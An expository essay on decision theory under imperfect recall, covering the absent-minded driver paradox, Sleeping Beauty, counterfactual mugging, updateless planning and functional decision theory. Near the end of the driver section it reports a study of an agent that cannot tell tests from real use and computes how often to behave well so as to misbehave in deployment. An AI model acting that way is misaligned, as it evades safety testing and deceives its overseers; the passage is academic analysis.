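Unlike the agent in Newcomb Insurance, the absent-minded driver does not always know which step he has reached. He is driving home on a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will have to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

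In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer critics of this problem, which they had introduced shortly before. They wanted to show that some details, such as whether an agent plans in advance and whether it can change its plan on the way, make no difference if the agent remembers everything but matter a great deal if it forgets. Forgetting alone doesn't make the two planning procedures conflict. The hiker who forgot the forecast still chose only once, whereas the driver may have to follow the same instruction twice on one journey.

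### The plan

If the driver can't randomize, he has two policies. Leaving whenever he sees an exit is worth 0 and driving on is worth 1, so he should plan to drive on. He can do better with a biased coin, which gives him a chance of acting differently at the two exits. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. He ends up in the dangerous area with probability 1 − p, at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

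4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

An updateless planner needs no further calculation. An online post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, represents the journey as a short program that calls the driver's algorithm once for each exit, with a random input each time. The algorithm averages the payoff over all possible inputs and returns "exit" for a third of them. This doesn't require a probability that the driver is at one exit rather than the other.

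A recursive planner has trouble getting started. He would want to leave at the last exit and drive on at the one before, but he won't know which one he has reached. So he has to predict what he will want to do at an exit he can't identify, and that depends on where he will think he is.

### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose the driver has planned to drive on with probability 2/3 and now sees an exit. On 300 such journeys he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second, on average, 200 times. Three-fifths of the exits he sees are first exits, so he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that this is the first. If he plans to drive on with probability p, that chance is 1/(1 + p).

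He now reconsiders. He believes that he will use whatever probability q he adopts both here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q², as it was in advance. If this is the second, q is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Altogether it is worth

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q).

At q = 2/3 this is 1.6, but at q = 1/3 it reaches its maximum of 1.8, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he was certain from the start that he would come to an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two reasonable ideas, that an agent should keep to a decision unless it receives new information or its tastes change, and that it should maximize expected payoff given its current beliefs.

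If he gives in, he will already have given in at the first exit, so he will drive on with probability 1/3 throughout. In advance, that policy is worth 1, which he could have had without a coin. He won't be content with 1/3 either. If he takes it to be his settled habit, he becomes 75% sure that he is at the first exit and prefers 1/2, and from 1/2 he moves to 5/12. In general, a driver with the habit p prefers (4 − 3p)/6. The only habit that he would leave unchanged is p = 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, in advance. This is what Piccione and Rubinstein call the time-consistent strategy, under which the driver leaves with probability 5/9. (At one point they write 5/9 as the probability of driving on, which is a slip.)

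They also report a puzzle from Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that arises even if the driver never considers changing his plan. With p fixed at 2/3, the journey is worth 4/3 to him before he sets out and 1.6 once he sees an exit. At the bar, he would consider 4/3 a fair price for calling off the journey, but he would refuse the same offer at the first exit, even though he was certain to reach it.

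### Control over one exit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but they deny that this creates an inconsistency. They argue that he is wrong to think he can reset his behaviour at both exits. At an exit he controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, even though he knows he will reason the same way at both. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options are as follows.

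| Choice at this exit | If it is the first (0.6) | If it is the second (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

Neither option is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other probability makes him indifferent. If he expects to drive on with probability c at the other exit, the advantage of driving on here over leaving is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), which is positive when c is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. The numerator is also the derivative of the plan's value in advance, 4c − 3c², so the driver is indifferent at an exit exactly when c maximizes that value. His plan is an equilibrium of deliberation, like the ones in Newcomb Insurance.

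Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one way to understand the problem but see no compelling reason to make it the only one. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what mysterious process would make a driver think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

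They also describe a test in which the driver controls later exits. Each time he reaches an exit, a program works out what he should do. He then types Y to follow its recommendation, or N to erase the program and drive on with some fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends driving on with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, N is worth 1.8 to him and Y only 1.6. The only recommendation he would never want to erase, whatever the alternative, is 4/9. This is a good answer to the claim that control over a later exit makes no sense, but the result depends on his treating his earlier answer as fixed. A driver who types N is never asked again. So if he regards his answer now as a sign of how he always answers, he can infer from typing N that he is at the first exit. The alternative is then worth only 1, so he types Y.

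The same difference appears when he has no coin. Piccione and Rubinstein think the conflict is strongest in this version, which Aumann and colleagues found uninteresting. The plan is to drive on at both exits, for a payoff of 1. A driver who treats his choice at the other exit as fixed can't settle on either act. If he expects to drive on everywhere, he gives each exit a probability of 1/2 and expects 2 from leaving. If he expects to leave, he is sure that this is the first exit and expects 4 from driving on once and leaving at the next. He stays undecided when he thinks he is 2/3 likely to drive on. Under EDT, leaving is a sign that he has reached only the first exit and will get 0, so he drives on as planned.

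In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) raises two further objections to Aumann and colleagues' answer. The first is that it works only for certain payoffs, and fails if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. This is incorrect, because the best plan with those payoffs is to drive on with probability 1/2, and exiting and driving on are then both worth 2 at an exit. The second objection is better. A driver who is sure he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit is indifferent between all the probabilities he could use at this one. He should expect to be equally indifferent at the other exit, so it is hard to see how he can be sure of using 2/3 there. Game theorists face this problem whenever an equilibrium requires a player to randomize. An updateless planner doesn't face it, because he evaluates the probabilities in advance, when every alternative to 2/3 has a lower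 expected payoff.

### Two agents in place of one

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, gets the same result by redescribing the driver. As Piccione and Rubinstein explain it, he replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests, and lets chance decide which of them acts first. Each acts at most once, so neither has an earlier choice to forget. In the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, each drives on with probability 2/3. An agent who gets his turn then raises his probability of having come first from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 0.6 by ordinary conditionalization.

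Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the original problem is difficult because one person acts at both exits, and that this game leaves that out. They doubt that anyone would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to go first. The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always drives on and the other always leaves. They get home if the one who drives on comes first, which happens half the time, so the equilibrium is worth 2. A single driver can't achieve this, because he would have to know which of the two agents he was.

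Halpern proposes that the driver should assume, when he reviews his plan, that he is at the first exit. Reviewing the plan is then the same as making it, so 2/3 remains optimal. This could make sense if he takes a wish to change the plan as a sign that this is his first chance to do so. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver who reviews his plan and confirms it has no such reason to rule out the second exit.

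### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's belief that he is 60% likely to be at the first exit is a self-locating belief. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs, and they usually discuss the question using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then make her forget that she woke, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

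Halfers say 1/2 because the coin is fair and she was certain to wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no evidence about how it landed. Thirders say 1/3 because she could be waking on Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails, and over many repetitions these three situations would occur equally often. Schwarz counts Adam Elga, Piccione and Rubinstein among the thirders, and David Lewis and Halpern among the halfers.

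A driver who decides by tossing a fair coin is in the same position as Beauty, because he reaches one exit if the coin tells him to leave at the first and two if it tells him to drive on. The 0.6 in the paradox came from counting exits, which is thirder reasoning. A halfer gives each complete journey the probability it had in advance, then divides that probability equally among the exits reached on that journey. The two methods compare as follows for a driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit.

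| | In advance | Thirder at an exit | Halfer at an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will end in the dangerous area | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Will end at home | 2/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Will end at the motel | 4/9 | 8/15 | 4/9 |
| Is at the first exit | – | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Expected payoff | 4/3 | 8/5 | 4/3 |

Schwarz uses this to dissolve the paradox. If a halfer driver assumes that he uses the same probability p at both exits, he values p at 4p − 3p² on the road as well as at home. His preferences among all the coins stay the same, so he doesn't want to change his plan. This also resolves Grove and Halpern's puzzle.

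The drawback is that the halfer ends up with a strange belief. Suppose a passenger tells the driver that this is the first exit. The driver had given that a probability of 2/3, half of which came from journeys that end in the dangerous area. So he now thinks he will drive on with probability 1/2, although he is about to toss a coin that he knows has a 2/3 chance of making him drive on. A thirder told the same thing thinks he will drive on with probability 2/3, which seems right for a coin he has not yet tossed.

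Schwarz's solution also requires the driver to treat his choice at one exit as settling his choice at the other. This is natural under EDT. If a halfer holds the other choice fixed, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, Schwarz's formula never favours a biased coin. The driver should drive on with probability 1 if he expects his probability of driving on at the other exit to be below about 0.74, and leave with probability 1 if he expects it to be higher, so no choice is stable. Schwarz tentatively suggests that a follower of CDT need not hold anything fixed, because the driver's forecast concerns what he does at any exit, including this one. But the result of driving on now depends on what he does at the next exit, and his present choice doesn't cause that later one.

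A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT therefore both arrive at the original plan, although the first values it at 4/3 and the second at 8/5. In a later article, *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz works through all four combinations of decision theory and way of forming beliefs, and finds that each leads to a different solution.

### The case for 0.53

A thirder who follows EDT departs from the plan. He counts the journeys to home and to the motel twice, because they pass two exits, so he values p at

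(2 × 4p(1 − p) + 2 × p²) / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p).

The best choice is p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, which he values at about 1.67. His belief about which exit he has reached changes with the probability he is considering. The driver who ended at 4/9 got a different answer because he held that belief fixed while he compared alternatives.

Milano and Perea's *Rational updating at the crossroads* (*Economics and Philosophy*, online February 2023, in print March 2024) defends 0.53 without appealing to EDT. Milano and Perea divide each of the three possible journeys into two periods, which gives six "centred" possibilities, each a combination of a journey and a time. Within each journey, the driver first treats the two periods as equally likely. Seeing an exit then rules out one of the six, in which it is the second period and he is already on his way into the dangerous area. Conditionalizing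 on this gives him the thirder's probabilities, and the expected payoff is the one in the formula above.

Most earlier writers assumed that the driver learns nothing at an exit, since he knew he would reach one. Milano and Perea deny this, so they think he can change his plan without being inconsistent, just as a hiker can after hearing a forecast. Their argument depends on including a moment after the driver has left the motorway, and on giving it the same initial weight as the moment when he reached the exit. If they gave the later moment no weight, the result would be 2/3 again.

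Milano and Perea also claim that only their solution protects the driver from a sure loss. In a Dutch book like the one against the dinner guest, a bookmaker offers one bet before the journey and another at every exit, both on whether the driver avoids the dangerous area. If he avoids it, he has reached two exits and made the later bet twice. They prove that he is safe from a sure loss if and only if his odds on avoiding the area are twice as high at an exit as before he set out.

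The theorem is correct, but it is about the driver's beliefs and doesn't single out 0.53. Aumann and colleagues' driver uses 2/3. He puts the odds of avoiding the area at 2 to 1 in advance and, as a thirder, at 4 to 1 when he is at an exit, so he is equally safe.

There is also a mismatch in how the argument treats the driver's choices. Milano and Perea let him value each bet at an exit on its own, because he doesn't control the bet at the other exit. Yet they let him value a probability of driving on as though he were choosing it for both exits. Suppose he treats the bets in the same way as the probability. He has a fair coin, so he thinks he is 1/2 likely to avoid the area in advance and 2/3 likely at an exit. The bookmaker offers him these bets:

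| Where the driver ends up | Bet before the journey | Bets at exits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or motel | −7 | 3 + 3 | −1 |
| Dangerous area | +8 | −11 | −3 |

He expects in advance to gain 0.5 from the first bet. At an exit, if he counts his acceptance as a sign that he accepts at both exits, he expects to gain 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 11 = 1/3, so he accepts both bets and loses whatever happens. A thirder who values each bet on its own would refuse at the exit, and so would a halfer who counts both. These two combinations also kept to the plan of 2/3.

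The driver who uses 0.53 also does worse by his own earlier judgement. Before setting out, he values this policy at about 1.28, so he would give up nearly 0.06 to be bound to 2/3. Milano and Perea recommend 2/3 if he must fix a probability before setting out. If he can choose on the road, however, they think he can't rationally commit himself to either probability, because 0.53 looks worse beforehand and he will regret 2/3 later. They add that Reflection doesn't apply to him, relying on a 2004 result by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that the principle can fail for a "later" time that the agent won't recognize when it comes. This is a good reason not to call the driver irrational for foreseeing a change in his beliefs, but his earlier self would still prefer to bind him.

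Milano and Perea also offer a model in which the conflict never arises. In this model, the absent-minded driver may pass an exit without noticing it, and he is unsure at which exits this will happen. When he sees an exit, he learns only that he won't miss both. If he had missed both, he would have reached the motel whatever he had planned, so ruling this out can't change which plan is better. The model is sound, but it changes the story, because the original driver notices every exit and then forgets it.

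### Beliefs that make CDT follow the plan

A driver who combines thirding with CDT sticks to his plan. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original article that a policy that is best in advance is also stable under this combination in any problem where the agent forgets and makes every choice itself. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the result extends to problems like Newcomb's, where the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

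They start from the idea that a predictor may work by simulating the agent. An agent facing the two boxes should then wonder whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she thinks each is equally likely, one-boxing has a 1/2 chance of putting $1 million in the box and a 1/2 chance of costing her $1,000, so its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing, even under CDT. The argument assumes that she cares about the real agent's winnings, whichever of the two she is.

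If the predictor is instead only 75% accurate, Cooper and colleagues treat it as tossing a coin to choose between simulating the agent and deciding at random whether to fill the box. The agent then faces a version of Sleeping Beauty, since she exists twice if the predictor simulates her and once if it does not. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer assigns 1/4, but both will take one box.

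Many forms of dependence are less simple. In another of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice before she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she chooses to cooperate both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

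This formula happens to describe someone who runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora would run six simulations in all, so Dorothea, as a thirder, thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is one of them. Under CDT, she can then settle on cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is also the best policy in advance. But she can also settle on 0, or on about 0.36, which is the worst policy, so the method allows the best policy without guaranteeing it.

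Exact simulations are possible only if the other party's behaviour is a particular kind of polynomial in the agent's probabilities. If the behaviour is merely continuous, the agent can approximate it with more and more simulations, and some of the policies that are stable in the approximations will approach the best one. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can use a rule that needs no simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. Under this rule, the more strongly a part of the world responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence she gives to being that part. They prove that the best policies are always stable under this rule.

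The results also require each party to randomize afresh whenever it acts. If a party's behaviour can jump in response to a small change in the agent's policy, then in some problems no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy stable. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that may exist, believes that her act makes the same act by that copy more likely, and gives no credence to being in a situation that can't occur.

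It is doubtful whether these are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Many different assignments fit the same problem, because one can always add simulations whose results nobody uses. Adding them could change Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation without changing which policies are stable. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. An updateless planner reaches the best policy without such beliefs, but someone committed to CDT may find the translation useful.

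### How hard the policies are to find

For two exits, the driver only has to maximize 4p − 3p². With more exits and more kinds of choice, the value of a policy is a polynomial in many variables, and the best policy becomes hard to find. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this task with two easier ones, finding an EDT equilibrium and finding a CDT equilibrium. In an EDT equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing what it does throughout any one set of situations that it can't tell apart. In a CDT equilibrium, it can't gain by changing its act on a single occasion. They measure gains from the start of the problem, so for the driver both equilibria are at 2/3, not 0.53.

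Every best policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but the converses are false. Suppose there are three exits and the driver gets 6 for leaving at the third and 0 otherwise. Always leaving is a CDT equilibrium, because if he drives on once he will still leave at the next exit and get nothing. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because driving on with probability 1/2 at every exit has an expected payoff of 0.75. The best probability is 2/3, with an expected payoff of about 0.89. An EDT equilibrium can also be poor if the agent has two separate choices and forgets the first. Suppose going left both times gives 1, going right both times gives 2 and anything else gives 0. An agent who expects to go left at one point should then go left at the other, so going left both times is an EDT equilibrium.

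The next table gives the results for a single agent. The best-policy task is to decide whether any policy reaches a given value.

| Task | With very high precision | With moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

Computer scientists consider a problem manageable if it can be solved in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. An algorithm can always solve problems in the classes PLS and CLS by repeated small improvements, though it may need an enormous number of them. The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of acts available at each point. Forgetting makes planning harder as well as less rewarding, since an agent with perfect memory can find even the best policy in polynomial time.

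Tewolde and colleagues argue that these problems matter for artificial agents because designers may have reasons to make an agent forget, such as privacy or safety testing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can't tell a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests. In one example, the agent's payoff in real use is 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well, but it gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The tester runs up to two tests, each with a probability of 4/5. Always misbehaving gives the agent an expected payoff of 2. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of about 2.43.

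The 2026 article compares algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of possible situations. The problems include tests of this kind, searches in which the agent must delete private information, and randomly generated problems. Gurobi, a commercial program, looks for the best policy. The other methods look for a CDT equilibrium by gradually adjusting the agent's probabilities. One of these, regret matching, makes an act more likely the more the agent would have gained so far by choosing it.

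| Method | Finished within the limits | Matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (an adaptive gradient method) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching is usually much faster than gradient descent and achieves at least as good a value. The comparison with AMSGrad is closer, since AMSGrad finished more often. But they reported AMSGrad's best result from 27 combinations of settings, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

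In the examples they list where Gurobi finished, and so proved which value was best, the faster methods also reached that value. On a testing problem with 13,000 situations, for instance, Gurobi took over four minutes and regret matching+ took about a second, and both reached 10.38. But on a random problem with 42,000 situations, regret matching+ ended with a policy worth 0.65, while Gurobi had found one worth 0.69 when it ran out of time.

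## Counterfactual mugging: keeping to the plan of a self who knew less

In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns a fact that seems to give her a reason to drop her plan. Unlike the absent-minded driver, whose trouble comes from forgetting, she forgets nothing. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks her for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $100, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on heads. She knows these rules. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $10.

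Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). His version uses larger sums, a request for $100 and a prize of $10,000, and reverses the roles of heads and tails. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post to 19 March 2009, about five months before Wei Dai proposed updateless planning. Nesov stipulates that the payment will change nothing else and that the predictor will never return, so the agent can't earn a reputation by paying.

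### The updateless rule

An updateless planner chooses the policy π\* that maximizes

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × u(h),

where h is a complete course of events, u(h) is its utility, and P(h | π) is the prior probability that events take that course if the agent's policy is π. When she observes o, she does π\*(o). She never drops a term from the sum because of what she has observed. Here only one observation calls for a choice, so she has two policies to compare.

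| Policy | If heads (1/2) | If tails (1/2) | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She therefore pays. The sum doesn't split into independent terms as it did for the hiker with the weather forecast, because what she gets on tails depends on what she would do on heads.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* represents the case as a short program with the coin as its input. On heads, the program runs the agent's algorithm and deducts the money if the answer is to pay. On tails, it predicts the algorithm's answer to heads and adds the prize if that answer is to pay. Given the input "heads", the algorithm still counts the tails run, because its answer affects the outcome there. It can ignore a run that never gives it this input and doesn't otherwise depend on its answer, which is why the rule usually gives the same results as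 conditionalization. Wei Dai's first version chose one output at a time rather than a whole policy, but the two versions agree when there is only one choice.

Paying can be the better plan even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right about her with probability r, then before the coin toss a plan to pay has an expected value of 50r − 5 and a plan to refuse has an expected value of 50(1 − r), so paying is better when r is above 0.55. The threshold is the same as in the toxin puzzle because the coin halves both the expected prize and the expected cost.

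### What a recursive planner does

A recursive planner first considers what she would do if the coin lands heads. Paying would then cost her $10 and gain her nothing, so she predicts that she would refuse. The predictor foresees this too, and she gets nothing however the coin lands. In Schwarz's terms, the plan to pay is choosable but not implementable.

If someone offers before the toss to bind her to paying on heads, she should be willing to pay up to $45 for that commitment. Nesov describes a contract under which she would forfeit ten times what the predictor asks for if she refused to pay. Facing a $100 penalty, she would pay the $10 on heads, and the contract would cost her nothing because she would never break it. But in his story she first hears of the game after the coin has landed, too late to sign such a contract.

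It also matters when she can bind herself. Suppose the predictor makes a detailed scan of her and later uses it to work out her answer. The table is based on the assumption that she never wonders whether she is the simulated agent.

| When she is free to bind herself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Binds herself to pay | Binds herself to pay |
| After the scan, before she sees the coin | Doesn't | Binds herself to pay |
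| After she sees heads | Doesn't | Doesn't |

After the scan, a follower of CDT thinks she can no longer affect the prediction, so a commitment would cost her $5 on average and gain her nothing. A follower of EDT still treats her commitment as evidence of what the scan will show. She changes her mind only when she sees heads, because she then knows there will be no prize.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how this timing could leave an artificial agent open to blackmail. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code threatens it with a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays because paying is cheaper. An agent with a policy of refusing never receives the threat. If the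 researcher has not yet obtained the code, an agent that follows CDT would rewrite itself to refuse.

In a second version, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. He works through that code to predict what the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. CDT treats what the original code implies as something the agent can't affect, so the agent sees no benefit in committing to refuse. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid making that commitment, since refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent that starts out with CDT won't turn itself into an updateless planner. It will protect itself only against predictions that people make from later versions of it.

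They add that an agent choosing among policies can always do at least as well as one that conditions on what it sees, because conditioning on everything is one of the policies. They name Gauthier as a forerunner of this idea, along with Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied it to an infinite problem in 2004, and Christopher Meacham, who proposed a similar procedure in 2010. The argument is sound if policies should be judged by the prior. That is easy to accept in the blackmail case, because an agent that refuses rarely suffers for it, but harder in counterfactual mugging, where the agent who pays loses $10 half the time.

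### An update that keeps the other branches

Vanessa Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism includes a way for an agent to update on what it sees and still keep to its original plan. She designed the theory for agents that are smaller than the world they live in. As she explains in an AXRP podcast interview (2021), an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent, so none of them can fully describe a world that contains the agent. Her agents therefore use hypotheses that leave some details open. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It scores each policy by its expected utility in the environment that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

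Each environment responds only to what the agent actually does. But the worst environment for one policy may not be the worst for another, so a policy's score can depend on every part of the policy. To represent a predictor, the theory uses one environment for each possible prediction and treats a wrong prediction as infinitely good for the agent. Since the agent plans for the worst environment, it never relies on a wrong prediction. The scores in counterfactual mugging are as follows.

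| Environment | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects her to pay | 45 | Infinite |
| Predictor expects her to refuse | Infinite | 0 |
| Worst case | 45 | 0 |

Suppose that the coin now lands heads. If the agent simply conditioned each environment on heads and took the worst case again, paying would score −10 and refusing would score 0, so she would refuse. Under Kosoy's rule, she keeps two more numbers for each environment. One is λ, the probability of reaching this observation. The other is b, the part of her expected utility that came from the branches she did not enter, which is the probability of those branches multiplied by her expected utility in them. The value of an act in an environment is then

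λ × (expected utility from here on) + b.

In the environment where the predictor expects her to pay, λ is 1/2 and b is 1/2 × 100 = 50, so paying is worth 1/2 × (−10) + 50 = 45. In the other environment b is 0, and refusing is worth 0. These are the same scores as before the toss, so she pays. She needs λ as well as b. If the predictor asked for $60, paying would be worth 1/2 × (−60) + 50 = 20 before the toss, but without λ she would calculate −60 + 50 = −10 and refuse.

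When the agent considers only one environment, b is the same for all her acts and λ multiplies the value of each act equally, so the rule recommends the same act as conditionalization. λ and b matter when she doesn't know which environment she is in and her choice affects which one is worst.

The rule also helps an agent who faces no predictor. Jaffray's agent, who disliked unknown odds, chose a dominated plan because she expected to bet on red after the coin toss. Suppose she instead judges each plan by its value under the worst mix of black and yellow balls. Betting on black after heads and on yellow after tails, with the $2 bonus each time, is worth $35.33 whatever the mix. After heads, she still counts what the bet on yellow would have been worth in each possible urn. Keeping to black therefore scores $35.33, while switching to red scores only $17.67, because the worst urn has no yellow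 balls. She doesn't want to change her plan, so she doesn't need a cooperative arrangement between her selves.

Kosoy says in the interview that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The method above works for counterfactual mugging because the coin lands heads half the time, so the predictor always risks being caught in a mistake. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a predictor who wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the large one is full will leave it empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so she never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. Her worst case is $1,000 whether or not she would have taken only the full box, so this method gives her no reason to prefer taking one box. The theory can represent this problem, but only with a more general kind of hypothesis.

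The rule is also more than a rule about belief. After heads, the agent is certain that the coin landed heads, and b records what she would have gained otherwise. She can't calculate b without a utility function and some knowledge of her policy in the other branches. Someone who thinks she should ignore the $100 once she can no longer get it will say she should ignore b too.

### Money for nothing

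When the coin has landed heads, the agent knows that paying won't bring her the prize. In the toxin puzzle, the agent who drinks has received the million dollars that the plan was meant to win, but the agent who pays here only loses $10. Some physicists believe that every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world, so she might pay to benefit copies of herself in other worlds. Nesov rules out this reason by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds.

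A commenter on his post offered a more familiar example, though it gives only weak support for paying the predictor. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has only two left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Many people would agree that they owe it to him, but they may be thinking about their friendship with Bob or the favours he might do them in future. Bob might also have given them the prize even if they would not have repaid him for a losing ticket, whereas the predictor gives money only to people who would pay if they lost.

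A symmetric version of the case gives a better argument for paying. Suppose the predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, and then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $90 whichever way the coin lands, while one who always refuses gets nothing, so refusing is certain to do worse than a policy she could have had. Followers of EDT may pay here without caring about the other branch, because paying on heads is good evidence that they would have paid on tails. A follower of CDT refuses, because her payment now doesn't cause the prize. This shows that ignoring other branches can leave an agent worse off in every branch, but the original case is harder, because there the agent who sees heads does end up worse off for paying.

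Defenders of paying often appeal to how well each kind of agent does overall. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes and then criticizes a view of this kind, that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of updateless planning, treat a choice as the output of a function that the predictor may also have computed. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares this to predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The forecast and the display agree because both depend on addition, though neither causes the other.

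In an online exchange, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic points out that FDT's followers would do badly if a government tortured everyone who believed in it. A respondent answers that one can invent such a law against any theory, so the example doesn't show which theory is right. Defenders of FDT call problems like this unfair and claim only that FDT succeeds in fair ones. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense because the predictor responds to what the agent would do, not to the theory behind it.

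Bomb, a case from the philosopher William MacAskill, shows that fairness doesn't settle the matter. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one. Taking the right box has a small cost. Taking the left box is free, but it kills her if it contains a bomb. She sees a bomb in the left box. Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the left box even when she sees a bomb in it is better, unless death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as the small cost. The policy does well because an agent who follows it will almost never see the bomb, but this agent does see it. Anyone who accepts the argument for paying $10 has to explain why it doesn't also apply here, or accept that she should take the box with the bomb.

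### Acts and policies

One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they are answering different questions. On this view, refusing is the right act once the coin has landed heads, and being someone who pays is the right policy. MacAskill defends a similar position in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which he calls the global version of CDT. He applies CDT separately to acts, to characters and to anything else an agent might have. It can then be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

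This fits what most people think before and after the toss, and it explains why a follower of CDT would pay to be bound. It is also consistent, because an act and a character have different effects. The predictor responds to the agent's character and has already done so by the time she acts.

But the agent who sees heads must either pay or refuse, and if she has the character that was best for her, she will pay. On this view, she was right to become someone who now acts wrongly. A defender can accept that description, as Gauthier's imagined objector did for the farmer, but it is harder to accept as advice for an agent deciding whether to hand over the money.

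### Fitting an agent into a problem

Abram Demski, in *Coherent Care*, argues against this division of labour. He distinguishes three aims a decision theorist might have: giving good advice to someone facing a choice, designing procedures that choose well, and understanding the agents that exist in nature. An adviser starts from the agent's beliefs, desires and available acts at one moment, which Demski calls a decision-point. At the decision-point after heads, the agent is certain of heads, so the adviser tells her to refuse.

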